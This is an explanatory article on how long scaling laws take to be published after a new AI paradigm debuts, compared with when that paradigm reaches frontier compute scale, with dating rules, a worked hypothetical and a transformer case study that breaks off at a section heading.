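# How long scaling laws take to appear after a new AI paradigm, compared with how fast the paradigm reaches frontier scale

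## What a scaling law is and why its publication date matters

A scaling law is an equation that researchers fit to the results of many small training runs and use to predict how well an AI system will do with more computing power, data or parameters. Developers use these equations to plan their largest runs, and outsiders use them to estimate what the next generation of models will be able to do. Each law covers one way of building AI, so researchers have to work out a new one for each new paradigm, meaning an architecture or training method that changes what developers scale up. They have sometimes done so before the new kind of system reached frontier scale, the size of the largest systems of the day, and sometimes only afterward.

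### Compute, parameters, data and loss

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple processing units. A model's parameters are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between these units. During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples, measures its mistakes and adjusts the parameters to reduce them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of the science, a modern general-purpose model is trained on billions or trillions of examples, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

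A language model is trained to predict the next token in a text, where tokens are words or pieces of words. The loss measures how badly it does this. It is the average, over a long text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model with a loss of 3 typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 20, and a model with a loss of 2 about 1 in 7. The loss on real text never reaches zero, because the preceding text doesn't fully determine the next token.

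Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a standard language model there is a handy approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gets the six by counting operations. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter is used in two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more.

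The formula roughly matches the compute reported for the largest model in Delphi, an open suite of language models from the Marin project. That model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens, according to the model card of *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, one of the smaller models in the suite. Six times 25 billion times 600 billion is 9 × 10²², close to the 10²³ FLOP on the card. The formula assumes that the model uses every parameter once per token, which isn't true of some other designs. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) had to count operations differently because they used convolutional networks, which apply the same parameters many times to one image.

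### A power law, worked through

Under a power law, multiplying the input by some factor always multiplies the output by a matching factor, wherever one starts. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of transformer language models followed a power law in compute with an exponent of about 0.05, provided the developer spent the compute well:

L = a × C^(−0.05)

Suppose compute rises tenfold. The constant a cancels out of the comparison, and the new loss is the old one times 10^(−0.05), which is 0.891. So the loss falls by about 11%. Setting a to 30, purely for convenience, gives these values:

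| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 3.00 | 1 in 20 |
| 10²¹ | 2.67 | 1 in 14 |
| 10²² | 2.38 | 1 in 11 |
| 10²³ | 2.12 | 1 in 8 |

Each row uses ten times as much compute as the one above it and reduces the loss by a smaller absolute amount. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the result's influence to the fact that the power laws hold over many orders of magnitude, so a developer can learn something about a model that needs a great deal of compute from one that needs very little.

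Many researchers add a floor to the equation, because some of the loss comes from the unpredictability of text and no amount of compute removes it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form as L = L∞ + A × C^(−α), where L∞ is the floor. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms of both sides turns the curve into a straight line with slope −α, and people extrapolate by extending that line.

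Leaving the floor out of the equation can make the exponent look less than half its true size, according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026). In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), one set of training runs gave an exponent of 0.044 without a floor and 0.065 with one. Different exponents in two papers may therefore come from different equations rather than different models.

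### Three questions before a large run

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that a developer can usually train a very large model only once. The developer therefore can't correct a bad choice of size by training again. According to Zheng and colleagues, the developer needs to know in advance what performance to expect, how to divide the compute between model size and data, and which settings to use. Small training runs can help with all three.

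To forecast performance, the developer trains a series of small models in the same way, fits the curve to their results and extends it to the larger budget. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes using this method to predict GPT-4's loss on a body of the company's own code. The small models had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the big run began, without looking at partial results, and it was very close. The Marin team registered its forecast beforehand and, using runs with 300 times less compute, predicted the final loss of the largest Delphi model to within 0.2%. The method has also worked outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to models of particle-physics data and then trained five larger ones, with up to 113 times the compute of any model in the fit. All five came within 1% of the predicted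 loss.

Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training starts, such as the learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the parameters) and the batch size (how many examples go into each adjustment). Their best values can change with scale, and that change can follow its own power law. Zheng and colleagues tested grids of learning rates and batch sizes on small game-playing agents, fitted power laws to the best combinations, and used those laws to pick settings for runs with ten times more compute. In the game Starpilot, agents trained with the predicted settings scored 32.02, compared with 32.3 for the best settings found by a full search at that scale. In Craftax, the scores were 63.46 and 64.76.

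Settings also determine whether a law appears at all. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to small language models, with 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no law. With 64, a law was visible but extrapolated badly, and they got an accurate one only with 256. Small models are more sensitive to settings than large ones. About 8% of random combinations came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. A messy plot of small models may therefore reflect only poor tuning.

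### The isoFLOP method

Dividing the budget is harder, because the same amount of compute can train many different models. For a budget of 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the approximation above implies that parameters times tokens must equal 10²⁰. The developer could train a model with 500 million parameters on 200 billion tokens, one with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, or one with 2 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. A model that is too small cannot absorb what the data contain, and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has trained on enough data. The loss is lowest at a size between these extremes.

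Hoffmann and colleagues introduced the usual way of finding that point. It goes by the name isoFLOP, meaning "equal FLOP", and works like this:

1. Fix a compute budget and train models of several sizes, giving each just enough data to use up the budget.
2. Plot the final loss against the logarithm of model size. The points form a valley. Fit a parabola to it and note the model size at the bottom.
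3. Repeat at larger budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues used nine, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.
4. Fit a power law through the bottoms of the valleys, and extend it to the budget of the planned run.

If the best model size grows as, say, the square root of compute, then with 100 times as much compute, the best model is ten times larger and trained on ten times as much data.

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon have all used the method, and shows that it has a systematic error. The method fits a parabola to a valley that isn't exactly one, so the fitted bottom can sit to one side of the true one, and poorly centred experiments make this worse. For Meta's Llama 3, the paper estimates that the method overstated the best number of tokens by about 60%. Such a mistake would waste about 6.5% of the training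 compute, which is modest because the valley is fairly flat near the bottom. An isoFLOP study is therefore good enough to plan with even when its exact numbers are off.

### Why the date matters

A scaling law's forecasts apply within one family of models. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that changing the training procedure or the data can change the curve, and that even without such a change, the forecast grows less certain the further one extrapolates. A new paradigm changes far more than the training procedure. The exponent, the floor and the list of things worth scaling may all differ, so researchers can't simply reuse the old constants.

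Outsiders can fit a new scaling law themselves to some extent. Lourie and colleagues trained their smallest models in under an hour on a single graphics processor. But someone has to find out what to vary and how to tune it, and then check the result against a large run, which is the expensive part. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the Delphi suite as 81 small runs at seven budgets, plus seven large runs to test the extrapolation. The largest of these still used less than a three-hundredth of the compute used for the largest Llama 3 model. Once a law is public, with its constants and its recipe, others can start from there. The researcher Leshem Choshen made this point in a September 2025 MIT News article, which presents scaling laws as a way for groups without vast resources to take part.

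Developers may well have had their own scaling laws before any were published. For GPT-4, OpenAI published a plot of its successful forecast but withheld the model's size and training compute, and marked the compute axis only in fractions of GPT-4's total. Readers could see that the company had a working law but could not use it themselves. The publication date therefore marks when outsiders became able to forecast, which may be well after developers could.

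For AI safety, the most important forecasts are of dangerous abilities. OpenAI called accurate prediction of future capabilities important for safety, and van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, want laws that help safety teams anticipate the scale at which models acquire such abilities. A scaling law for loss does not directly predict this scale. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) pointed out early on that loss improves smoothly with scale, while specific abilities can appear without warning. These abilities are hard to predict partly because small models score near zero on hard tests, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

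Van Adrichem and colleagues offer a partial remedy: they give small models graded hints until they start to score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an ordinary scaling law fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP missed the score of the 10²³ FLOP Delphi model by 13 percentage points, while the version with hints came within 3. But the method needs worked solutions or a stronger model to supply the hints, and it was tested on academic questions, which are very different from tasks such as helping with a cyberattack. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) also found that forecasts of pass rates on the benchmark it studied were useful only when the largest small model used at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute.

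A published law helps outsiders predict a model's loss from its compute, which is one step toward predicting its abilities. Without it, they must rely on weaker evidence, such as the trend in test scores across released models. A new paradigm can also disrupt that trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extrapolated the scores of leading models and then examined the models released after its cutoff date. Every later model that advanced the frontier was a reasoning model, a type the paper describes as a paradigm shift.

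It matters whether a scaling law is published before or after frontier-scale training, as well as how long it takes to appear. A law published beforehand gives outsiders a chance to forecast what the largest models can do before anyone builds them. Otherwise, they find out by testing the finished models. How much they gain also depends on what the study contains, which ranges from a plot of results to a full rule for dividing a compute budget.

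### Five paradigms

The transformer is the architecture behind most of today's leading models. Its attention mechanism lets the model determine which parts of the input are relevant to which others, such as which earlier words matter for predicting the next one.

A mixture-of-experts model splits parts of the network into many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. This lets the model have a huge number of parameters while using relatively little compute per token. Its developers have to choose the number of experts as well as the model size and the amount of data.

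Vision transformers apply the transformer to images. They cut a picture into small square patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens.

Diffusion models generate images, video and other data. In training, the network learns to remove noise added to real examples. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes noise step by step.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning starts from a language model that has finished its basic training. The model writes out its reasoning on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and the training algorithm rewards the attempts that reach a correct answer. Scaling laws are harder to work out here than the older ones were, because the model produces its own training data, which change as it improves, and because the natural measure of success, the share of problems solved, may not change as smoothly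 as a loss.

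## How to date a debut, a scaling law and arrival at frontier scale

Comparing these five paradigms requires three dates for each: its debut, its first scaling study, and the first model that took it to frontier scale. Two careful people can read the same papers and choose dates a year apart, or disagree about whether the scaling law or the frontier model came first, so it's best to set the rules for choosing dates before looking at any results.

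### Step 1: the debut

A new paradigm's debut can be dated to at least three events: when someone proposes the idea, when someone (often someone else) gets it to work in the form that developers later scale up, and when a company first sells it.

Decades can pass between an idea and the hardware and data needed to train a model on it, and until then there are no training runs to fit a curve to. The date of the first idea is therefore better suited to a history of who deserves credit, or a study of how long ideas take to mature, than to timing scaling laws. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, which sets the entry rules for the research organisation's public database of AI models, admits a model only if someone trained it. The rules admit the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning systems, and exclude a historically important theory of such systems because it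 came with no trained model.

The product date is easy to establish and suits questions about users or regulation, but it is a poor choice for measuring a lag. Companies launch when it suits their business, and a scaling law can come out before the launch, which would make the lag negative. Sometimes, though, the product is also the first public demonstration that the paradigm works. Reasoning models come close to this, since Epoch AI treats OpenAI's o1-preview as the first of them while allowing that it arguably had precursors.

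The first working demonstration is the best starting point, because from then on outsiders know that the approach works and have a reason to study how it scales. A reasonable minimum standard for "working" is that the system came close to existing methods on a task people already cared about.

### Step 2: the scaling study

Researchers use "scaling law" loosely. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling trends and found that 45 put numbers on a law. Some of these laws predict performance, while others give the best ratio of model size to data. A few of the other papers showed at most a line of best fit, without explaining how they drew it. These differences suggest three grades, each with a test that a reader can apply to any paper.

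| Grade | What the paper contains | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Trend plot | Results at four or more scales, with no equation | Can a reader see how performance changes with scale? |
| Fitted law | An equation with its constants | Can a reader put in a new scale and calculate a predicted result? |
| Allocation law | A fitted rule for dividing a budget | Can a reader with 10²² FLOP calculate how large a model to train, and on how much data? |

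A paper that meets a harder grade also counts for the easier ones. If the first study of a paradigm reports an allocation law, all three grades get the same date.

A scaling law needs at least four scales to count here because a power law with a floor has three constants, and a curve with three constants can usually pass exactly through three points, so three models can't show that the equation is wrong. Four is also the smallest number of data points that Li and colleagues found behind any law in their survey (most had fewer than 50). A paper that only compares a small, a medium and a large model therefore doesn't qualify, even if its title includes "scaling".

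The points may come from separate models or from checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different stages of training. But nearly every paper plots a single model improving as it trains, so such a plot should count only if its horizontal axis shows compute and the paper uses it to show the effect of extra compute. Checkpoints are also weaker evidence. When Lourie and colleagues lowered the learning rate toward the end of each run, the squared error of their extrapolations fell by 98%, and a checkpoint from the middle of a run is saved before that step.

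The boundary between a fitted law and an allocation law takes a little algebra. A common form of fitted law, which Hoffmann and colleagues made popular, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Since compute is about 6 × N × D, a fixed budget C leaves D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the equation and finding the N with the lowest loss gives

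best N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), with G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, the exponent is one half, which is the square-root rule from the isoFLOP example.

A reader can sometimes derive an allocation rule from a paper that doesn't state one, but it is safer not to count such a rule. The experiments may have covered too narrow a range of tokens-per-parameter ratios to find the best one, and then the rule partly reflects which models were trained. Li and colleagues showed this by refitting the same kind of law to subsets of their models. They got a best ratio below 18 for budgets above 10²² FLOP when they used only models with at most 18 tokens per parameter, and one above 22 when they used only models with at least 22. An allocation law should therefore date from the first paper that states the rule.

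The study must also test models that have the feature that makes the paradigm new. Li and colleagues trace power laws in AI back to a 2001 study by Banko and Brill, who found that error followed a power law in dataset size on a task of choosing between easily confused words. If that study counted, the transformer would have a publication lag of about minus sixteen years. Similarly, a law fitted to ordinary transformers doesn't count as one for mixture-of-experts models.

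A grade describes what a study offers, and the study can still be wrong. According to Li and colleagues, most of the papers in their survey didn't report any meaningful check of their law, and only 13 of the 51 involved training a model with more than 2 billion parameters. Still, counting only laws that passed a check wouldn't be much use for dating, because it would exclude the most influential scaling law of its time. That law comes from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 study, which Li and colleagues list among those without a check. The first law should keep its date, and the date of any correction should go next to it.

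The best evidence of a scaling law's quality is how well it forecasts a run larger than any used in the fit. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds a useful check on the residuals, the differences between the actual results and the fitted curve. The equation is probably adequate if the residuals look like random noise. If they drift with model size, for example from too low in small models to too high in large ones, the equation is probably missing something, and the forecast may be wrong even if the fit looks good.

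### Step 3: frontier scale

In a May 2024 analysis, Epoch AI defined frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when released. The threshold rises as developers train larger models. Epoch had previously used a cutoff of 0.76 standard deviations above average training compute, measured on a logarithmic scale over a two-year window. It switched because the top-ten rule is simpler and less sensitive to outliers and small models.

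Epoch AI's database page gave the cutoff for frontier models as the top ten in July 2026 and the top five in November. The choice hardly affects long-run trends. With any cutoff from 5 to 20, frontier compute grew by a factor of 5.15 to 5.44 a year from 2010 to May 2024. But the cutoff can make a big difference to the date on which one paradigm arrives at frontier scale. Ten is safer than five because one bad estimate is less likely to decide the result in a longer list.

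Epoch also classes models trained with over 10²³ FLOP as "large-scale", a fixed threshold that some regulatory frameworks share. It is easy to apply, but it no longer identifies frontier models. GPT-3, at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, was the largest model in the world in 2020. By November 2026, Epoch had flagged 521 models as possibly over the threshold. A paradigm that crosses 10²³ FLOP today has become expensive, but it may still be far from the frontier.

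Ranking models by compute is also difficult because developers often don't publish the figures. Epoch has them for only 1,429 of its 3,731 models. If the ranking omits a very large model, the threshold for frontier scale looks lower than it was, and a new paradigm may seem to reach it earlier than it did.

Many of the figures are estimates. Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses the example of ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model that took about 2,500 chip-days to train. Epoch multiplies this by the chip's peak speed (1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second), by the 86,400 seconds in a day, and by 0.3, because chips in real training runs fall well short of their peak. The result is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The 0.3 is an assumption. Large runs typically achieve 0.3 to 0.5 of peak speed, so the true figure could be two-thirds higher. For mixture-of-experts models, Epoch counts only the active experts, so a model with a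 huge number of parameters can still fall short of the frontier.

Epoch labels each record by how far off it might be and intends the stated range to contain the true value 90% of the time. The last column below converts these ranges into time, assuming that frontier compute grows fourfold a year, about the rate Epoch found for 2018 to 2024.

| Label | Accurate within a factor of | Typical basis | Time for the frontier to grow that much |
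|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | The developer's own figures, or nearly complete details | 10 months |
| Likely | 10 | An important detail is missing, such as the number format | 20 months |
| Speculative | about 30 | Plausible guesses at unreported details, sometimes from leaks | 29 months |

If a model appears to just reach the frontier threshold but actually used a third of the estimated compute, it belongs to the frontier of ten months earlier, and the paradigm hasn't arrived yet. A frontier date based on one speculative record should therefore have a wide range. Release dates are a smaller source of error. When Epoch knows only the year, it enters 1 July, so a date of 1 July can be off by six months.

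For some fields, the field frontier, meaning the largest or best systems within the field, is a fairer test of arrival than the overall top ten. Image generation is one example. According to Epoch AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 reported using under 10²³ FLOP to train it, while GPT-4, released about a year earlier, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵, more than 200 times as much. As of mid-2025, Epoch had not identified any image model above 10²⁵ FLOP. By the overall rule, a paradigm for generating images might never arrive, even if every leading image developer had adopted it. The field frontier was also the fairer test for language models until around mid-2020, when, according to Epoch, the largest of them caught up with the overall frontier.

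The field frontier is a less precise standard. Image developers often don't disclose their compute, and the leading image and video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI relies on evidence such as user preferences. The largest model may also not be the best. Epoch's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 at tasks including coding and search, despite probably using less training compute. A field-frontier date is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether it refers to the largest model or the best one.

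**Reinforcement learning.** Training compute alone is a poor measure of frontier scale for this paradigm because reinforcement learning is applied to an already trained language model. Epoch AI estimates that, among three reasoning models from 2025, the reinforcement learning stage used about 20% as much compute as pretraining for DeepSeek-R1, under 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and under 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning.

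If frontier scale is measured by total training compute, a developer could bring the paradigm to the frontier almost immediately by adding a trivial amount of reinforcement learning to a top-ten language model. A model could also outperform all others on difficult mathematics and still count as small if only the new stage is measured. Outsiders can't fill in the missing compute figures from test scores. Epoch does this for some ordinary language models, but not for reasoning models such as o1, because they use extra compute when answering questions, which may change the relation between scores and training compute.

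It is unclear what to include when measuring a paradigm's scale. Older game-playing systems such as AlphaGo Zero used most of their training compute to simulate games, and Epoch left them out of its main frontier trend because they distorted it. Cost is a poor substitute for a count of operations. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that chips run further below their peak speed in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, so a dollar buys fewer operations. It also estimates that final runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. A company can therefore spend heavily on a paradigm well before any finished model appears in a ranking.

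For reinforcement learning, the main frontier date should be when a model trained this way first ranked among the best systems on reasoning tasks. The compute used in the reinforcement learning stage should appear beside that date where an estimate exists.

### Step 4: the subtraction

The rest is arithmetic:

publication lag = date of the scaling study − date of the debut

frontier lag = date of the first frontier model − date of the debut

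gap = publication lag − frontier lag

A positive gap means the paradigm reached frontier scale before anyone published the scaling law. Gaps should always have a sign, as in "+6 months" or "−5 months", because "a gap of six months" could mean either order. They should also be listed with the grade and the type of frontier, since each combination has its own gap. If no one has published a law yet, the publication lag is "more than" the time elapsed so far.

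Both lags are measured from the debut, so its date cancels out, and the gap between them is the date of the scaling-law study minus the date of the frontier model. People who disagree about when a paradigm began can still agree on whether its scaling law appeared before the frontier model.

A paper should be dated by its first submission to arXiv, the public repository where AI researchers usually post their work before peer review, or by when a company put the same material on its own website, if that was earlier. Conference dates come months later and depend on the conference calendar. Citations of the same paper can therefore give different years. Li and colleagues date an early scaling study by Rosenfeld and others to 2019, while Lourie and colleagues date it to 2020.

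### An invented paradigm

Suppose that a paradigm called relay networks has the following history, in months from the first paper about the idea.

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A theoretical paper proposes relay networks |
| 14 | The first working model comes out |
| 22 | A paper plots results for five model sizes |
| 26 | A relay network becomes one of the largest models in its field |
| 30 | A company launches the first product |
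| 33 | Researchers post a fitted law on arXiv |
| 38 | A relay network enters the overall top ten |
| 41 | The researchers present the fitted law at a conference |
| 44 | Another group posts an allocation law |
| 47 | A relay network enters the overall top five |

The standard choices are the working model, the fitted law and the overall top ten. Each later row changes one of them.

| Choice | Publication lag | Frontier lag | Gap |
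|---|---|---|---|
| Standard choices | 19 | 24 | −5 |
| Debut at the first idea | 33 | 38 | −5 |
| Debut at the first product | 3 | 8 | −5 |
| Trend plot | 8 | 24 | −16 |
| Allocation law | 30 | 24 | +6 |
| Overall top five | 19 | 33 | −14 |
| Field frontier | 19 | 12 | +7 |
| Law dated by the conference | 27 | 24 | +3 |

Moving the debut changes the publication lag from 3 months to 33 but does not change the gap between the scaling law and frontier scale. The other choices all change that gap, and three of them reverse which came first. The conference date is the most troublesome of these because it involves two dates for the same paper. Depending on which is used, the law comes either five months before frontier scale or three months after it.

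The nine months between the top ten and the top five follow from how fast a paradigm gains on the frontier. Suppose the largest relay networks grow tenfold a year and the frontier fourfold, so that relay networks gain on it by a factor of 2.5 a year. If fifth place takes twice as much compute as tenth, relay networks need about nine months to move from tenth to fifth. A paradigm that gained more slowly would need longer.

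### Common errors

The definition of a debut already relies on some hindsight, since nobody knows at the time which version of an idea developers will later scale up. Picking the paper that became famous adds more hindsight and can make the lags look short, because that paper may have appeared just before the paradigm took off. A better approach is to write down the criteria, list every paper that meets them, and take the earliest. Someone watching a new paradigm in real time lacks hindsight and may not recognise the debut until a year after it happened.

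Later versions of papers cause dating errors that are harder to notice. Lourie and colleagues first posted their paper in August 2026, but a later PDF is dated 22 October, so a reader who copied that date would date the paper two months late. Authors also add results when they revise. If the equation first appears in the third version, the law dates from that version, which a reader can discover only by opening the first version.

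It's also easy to mix grades by accident, for example by comparing one paradigm's trend plot with another's allocation law. For relay networks those two studies are 22 months apart, a gap that could easily hide any real difference between two paradigms.

The frontier date should be the date on which the developer released or announced the model, even if details leaked earlier. Leaked details can still help with estimating a model's compute, and Epoch's speculative records sometimes rely on them. If a leak had revealed the large relay network in month 31, seven months early, using that date would change the gap from −5 to +2. Rumours that a company has its own scaling law shouldn't be used to date the law either, because nobody outside the company can calculate anything from them.

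## Transformers: a law in time for GPT-3, and its correction

The transformer debuted on 12 June 2017, when Ashish Vaswani and seven co-authors, most of them at Google, posted *Attention Is All You Need*. The paper described the new architecture and showed it beating every published system at translating English into German, which comfortably meets the standard for a debut.

This section dates the transformer's debut to June 2017. The model introduced then used an encoder to read the source sentence and a decoder to write the translation, while most later language models kept only the decoder. Counting from the decoder-only form would move the debut to OpenAI's first GPT model, in June 2018, and shorten every lag in this section by a year. June 2017 is the better date because developers went on to scale up both forms, and the choice doesn't affect whether the law or the frontier came first.

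### Power laws without transformers

The first big scaling study after the transformer's debut included no transformers. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* in December 2017. They trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, roughly doubling the amount of training data each time. In all four fields the error fell as a power law in the amount of data. The exponents ran from about 0.07 for models that predict words to about 0.3 for speech and images, whereas most theory had predicted 0.5 or 1. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

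This study doesn't count under the dating rules because none of its models was a transformer. Otherwise, it would be a fitted law with a publication lag of six months. Most of its language and speech models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a running memory forward. Some also had an attention mechanism, but they were still recurrent.

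Hestness and colleagues also found that, in their experiments, a better architecture lowered the whole curve but didn't change the exponent. If that held generally, new scaling laws would be much less necessary, because a forecaster could take the exponent from the old paradigm, train a few models of the new kind to see how far the curve had dropped, and extrapolate.

### The first equation fitted to transformers

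By February 2019, 20 months after the debut, the transformer had at least a trend plot, because OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 charted results for four model sizes. The first fitted law came in September 2019, at 27 months, from Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*. They wanted one equation that would give the error for any combination of model size and dataset size. Its core has the form that Hoffmann and colleagues made popular two and a half years later:

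error = a/n^α + b/m^β + c

where n is the amount of data, m the number of parameters and c the floor. The 2019 version has an extra term for models so small, or so short of data, that they do no better than guessing.

The only transformer in the study was Transformer-XL, a variant that can carry over information from earlier text. Rosenfeld and colleagues trained it at seven sizes, from about 10,000 to 41 million parameters, on up to 100 million words of Wikipedia. They fitted the equation to the smaller configurations and used it to predict the performance of the larger ones. The predictions were off by 0.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7%. They did the same with a non-transformer image model on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. There they fitted the equation to configurations with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, and the average error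 was 4.5%.

It's a close call whether this was also an allocation law. In their discussion the team minimised model size times data for a given error and got a condition for the most efficient ratio between the two:

(bβ/α) × n^α / m^β = 1

This is the condition behind Hoffmann's rule, with different names for the constants. But the study presents it as one example of what the equation could do. The example assumes a fixed number of passes over the data, and the study includes no training run at the recommended ratio to check whether it was best. It is safer to call the study a fitted law, though a reader who counts it as an allocation law would date the first such law four months earlier.

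*One Epoch Is All You Need*, from June 2019, is an even earlier candidate. It proposed a heuristic for matching model size to the number of training steps, and predicted that better matching might cut the cost of training models such as GPT-2 by a factor of ten. But its power law describes how the loss of a model of a given size falls during training, so it doesn't count as a scaling law here.

### Kaplan's laws

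OpenAI's page for the study by Kaplan and colleagues is dated 23 January 2020, 31 months after the transformer's debut. The study's scale was very different from Rosenfeld's. The team trained decoder-only transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

They first found that the shape of the network hardly mattered. With the number of parameters fixed, varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. They could therefore describe a model by its size alone, and three power laws followed.

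| What limits performance | Law | Effect of doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | Loss falls 5% |
| Training tokens (D) | L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | Loss falls 6% |
| Compute (C), well spent | L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | Loss falls 3% |

Compute here is in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Each law holds only when the other quantities aren't limiting performance. For example, a model with 1.5 billion parameters should reach a loss of about 2.3 if it has as much data as it can use. With too little data, its loss will be higher, and adding parameters will barely help.

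To work out how best to use a compute budget C, Kaplan and colleagues fitted another equation that gives the loss from model size and the number of training steps. They could then find the model size with the lowest loss for any budget. The best model size grew as C^0.73 and the data only as C^0.27. Most of any new compute should therefore go into a bigger model, and the developer should stop training it early, at about 10% above the loss it would eventually reach. By their estimate, this used 65% less compute than the usual practice of training a smaller model almost to convergence.

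Kaplan's group found that the model should grow faster than the data, and noted that Hestness's group had earlier found the reverse. Both groups had fitted good-looking power laws, though they had used different architectures and weren't asking exactly the same question.

### Did transformers need their own law?

Kaplan's team also trained LSTMs on the same data. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but did worse on later tokens, where the useful context may be hundreds of words back. This doesn't settle whether the two architectures have different scaling exponents.

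In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that directly with small models of up to 29 million parameters. After subtracting a floor of 1.9 from the loss, they found that it fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. A transformer trained without several refinements that became standard after 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, so most of the difference in exponents seems to come from the architecture itself.

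On these figures, a forecaster who used the LSTM exponent for transformers would have expected 10,000 times more compute to remove 46% of the loss above the floor, while the transformer exponent gives 58%. Hestness's claim looks wrong for this change of design, though it may hold for smaller ones. I'd be more confident if the models were larger and if anyone had tuned LSTMs as thoroughly as transformers. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings might narrow the gap.

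### When transformers reached the frontier

Four transformers from 2019 and 2020 are candidates for the first to reach frontier scale. Their published sizes and training details allow rough estimates of their training compute.

| Model | Announced | Frontier lag (months) | Rough calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (Nvidia) | August 2019 | 26 | 6 × 8.3 billion parameters × 157 billion tokens | 8 × 10²¹ |
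| T5-11B (Google) | October 2019 | 28 | 3 × 11 billion parameters × 1 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²² |
| Meena (Google) | January 2020 | 31 | 1,024 chips for 30 days at 30% of peak speed | 1 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 35 | 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens | 3 × 10²³ |

T5 gets a multiplier of 3 instead of 6 because it has an encoder and a decoder, and each token passes through only one of them.

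T5-11B very probably made the overall top ten, because fewer than ten systems had used more compute, mainly game players such as AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five. Megatron-LM is harder to place because its compute was close to that of several large image and translation models, so a modest error in any of the estimates could move it in or out. GPT-2 might even have qualified in February 2019, but OpenAI didn't publish how long it trained the model. October 2019 is a reasonable date under the top-ten rule. It gives a frontier lag of 28 months, which could be off by several months and is more likely too long than too short.

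Under a stricter definition, transformers reached the frontier when one matched the very largest systems rather than the tenth largest. GPT-3, which used about ten times as much compute as T5-11B, seems to be the first to have done so, which gives a frontier lag of 35 months. That timing fits Epoch AI's judgement that the largest language models caught up with the overall frontier around mid-2020.

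(The field frontier is no help here. If it means the best system in the field, the transformer arrived on the day of its debut, because it already held the record in translation.)

### What GPT-3 took from the law

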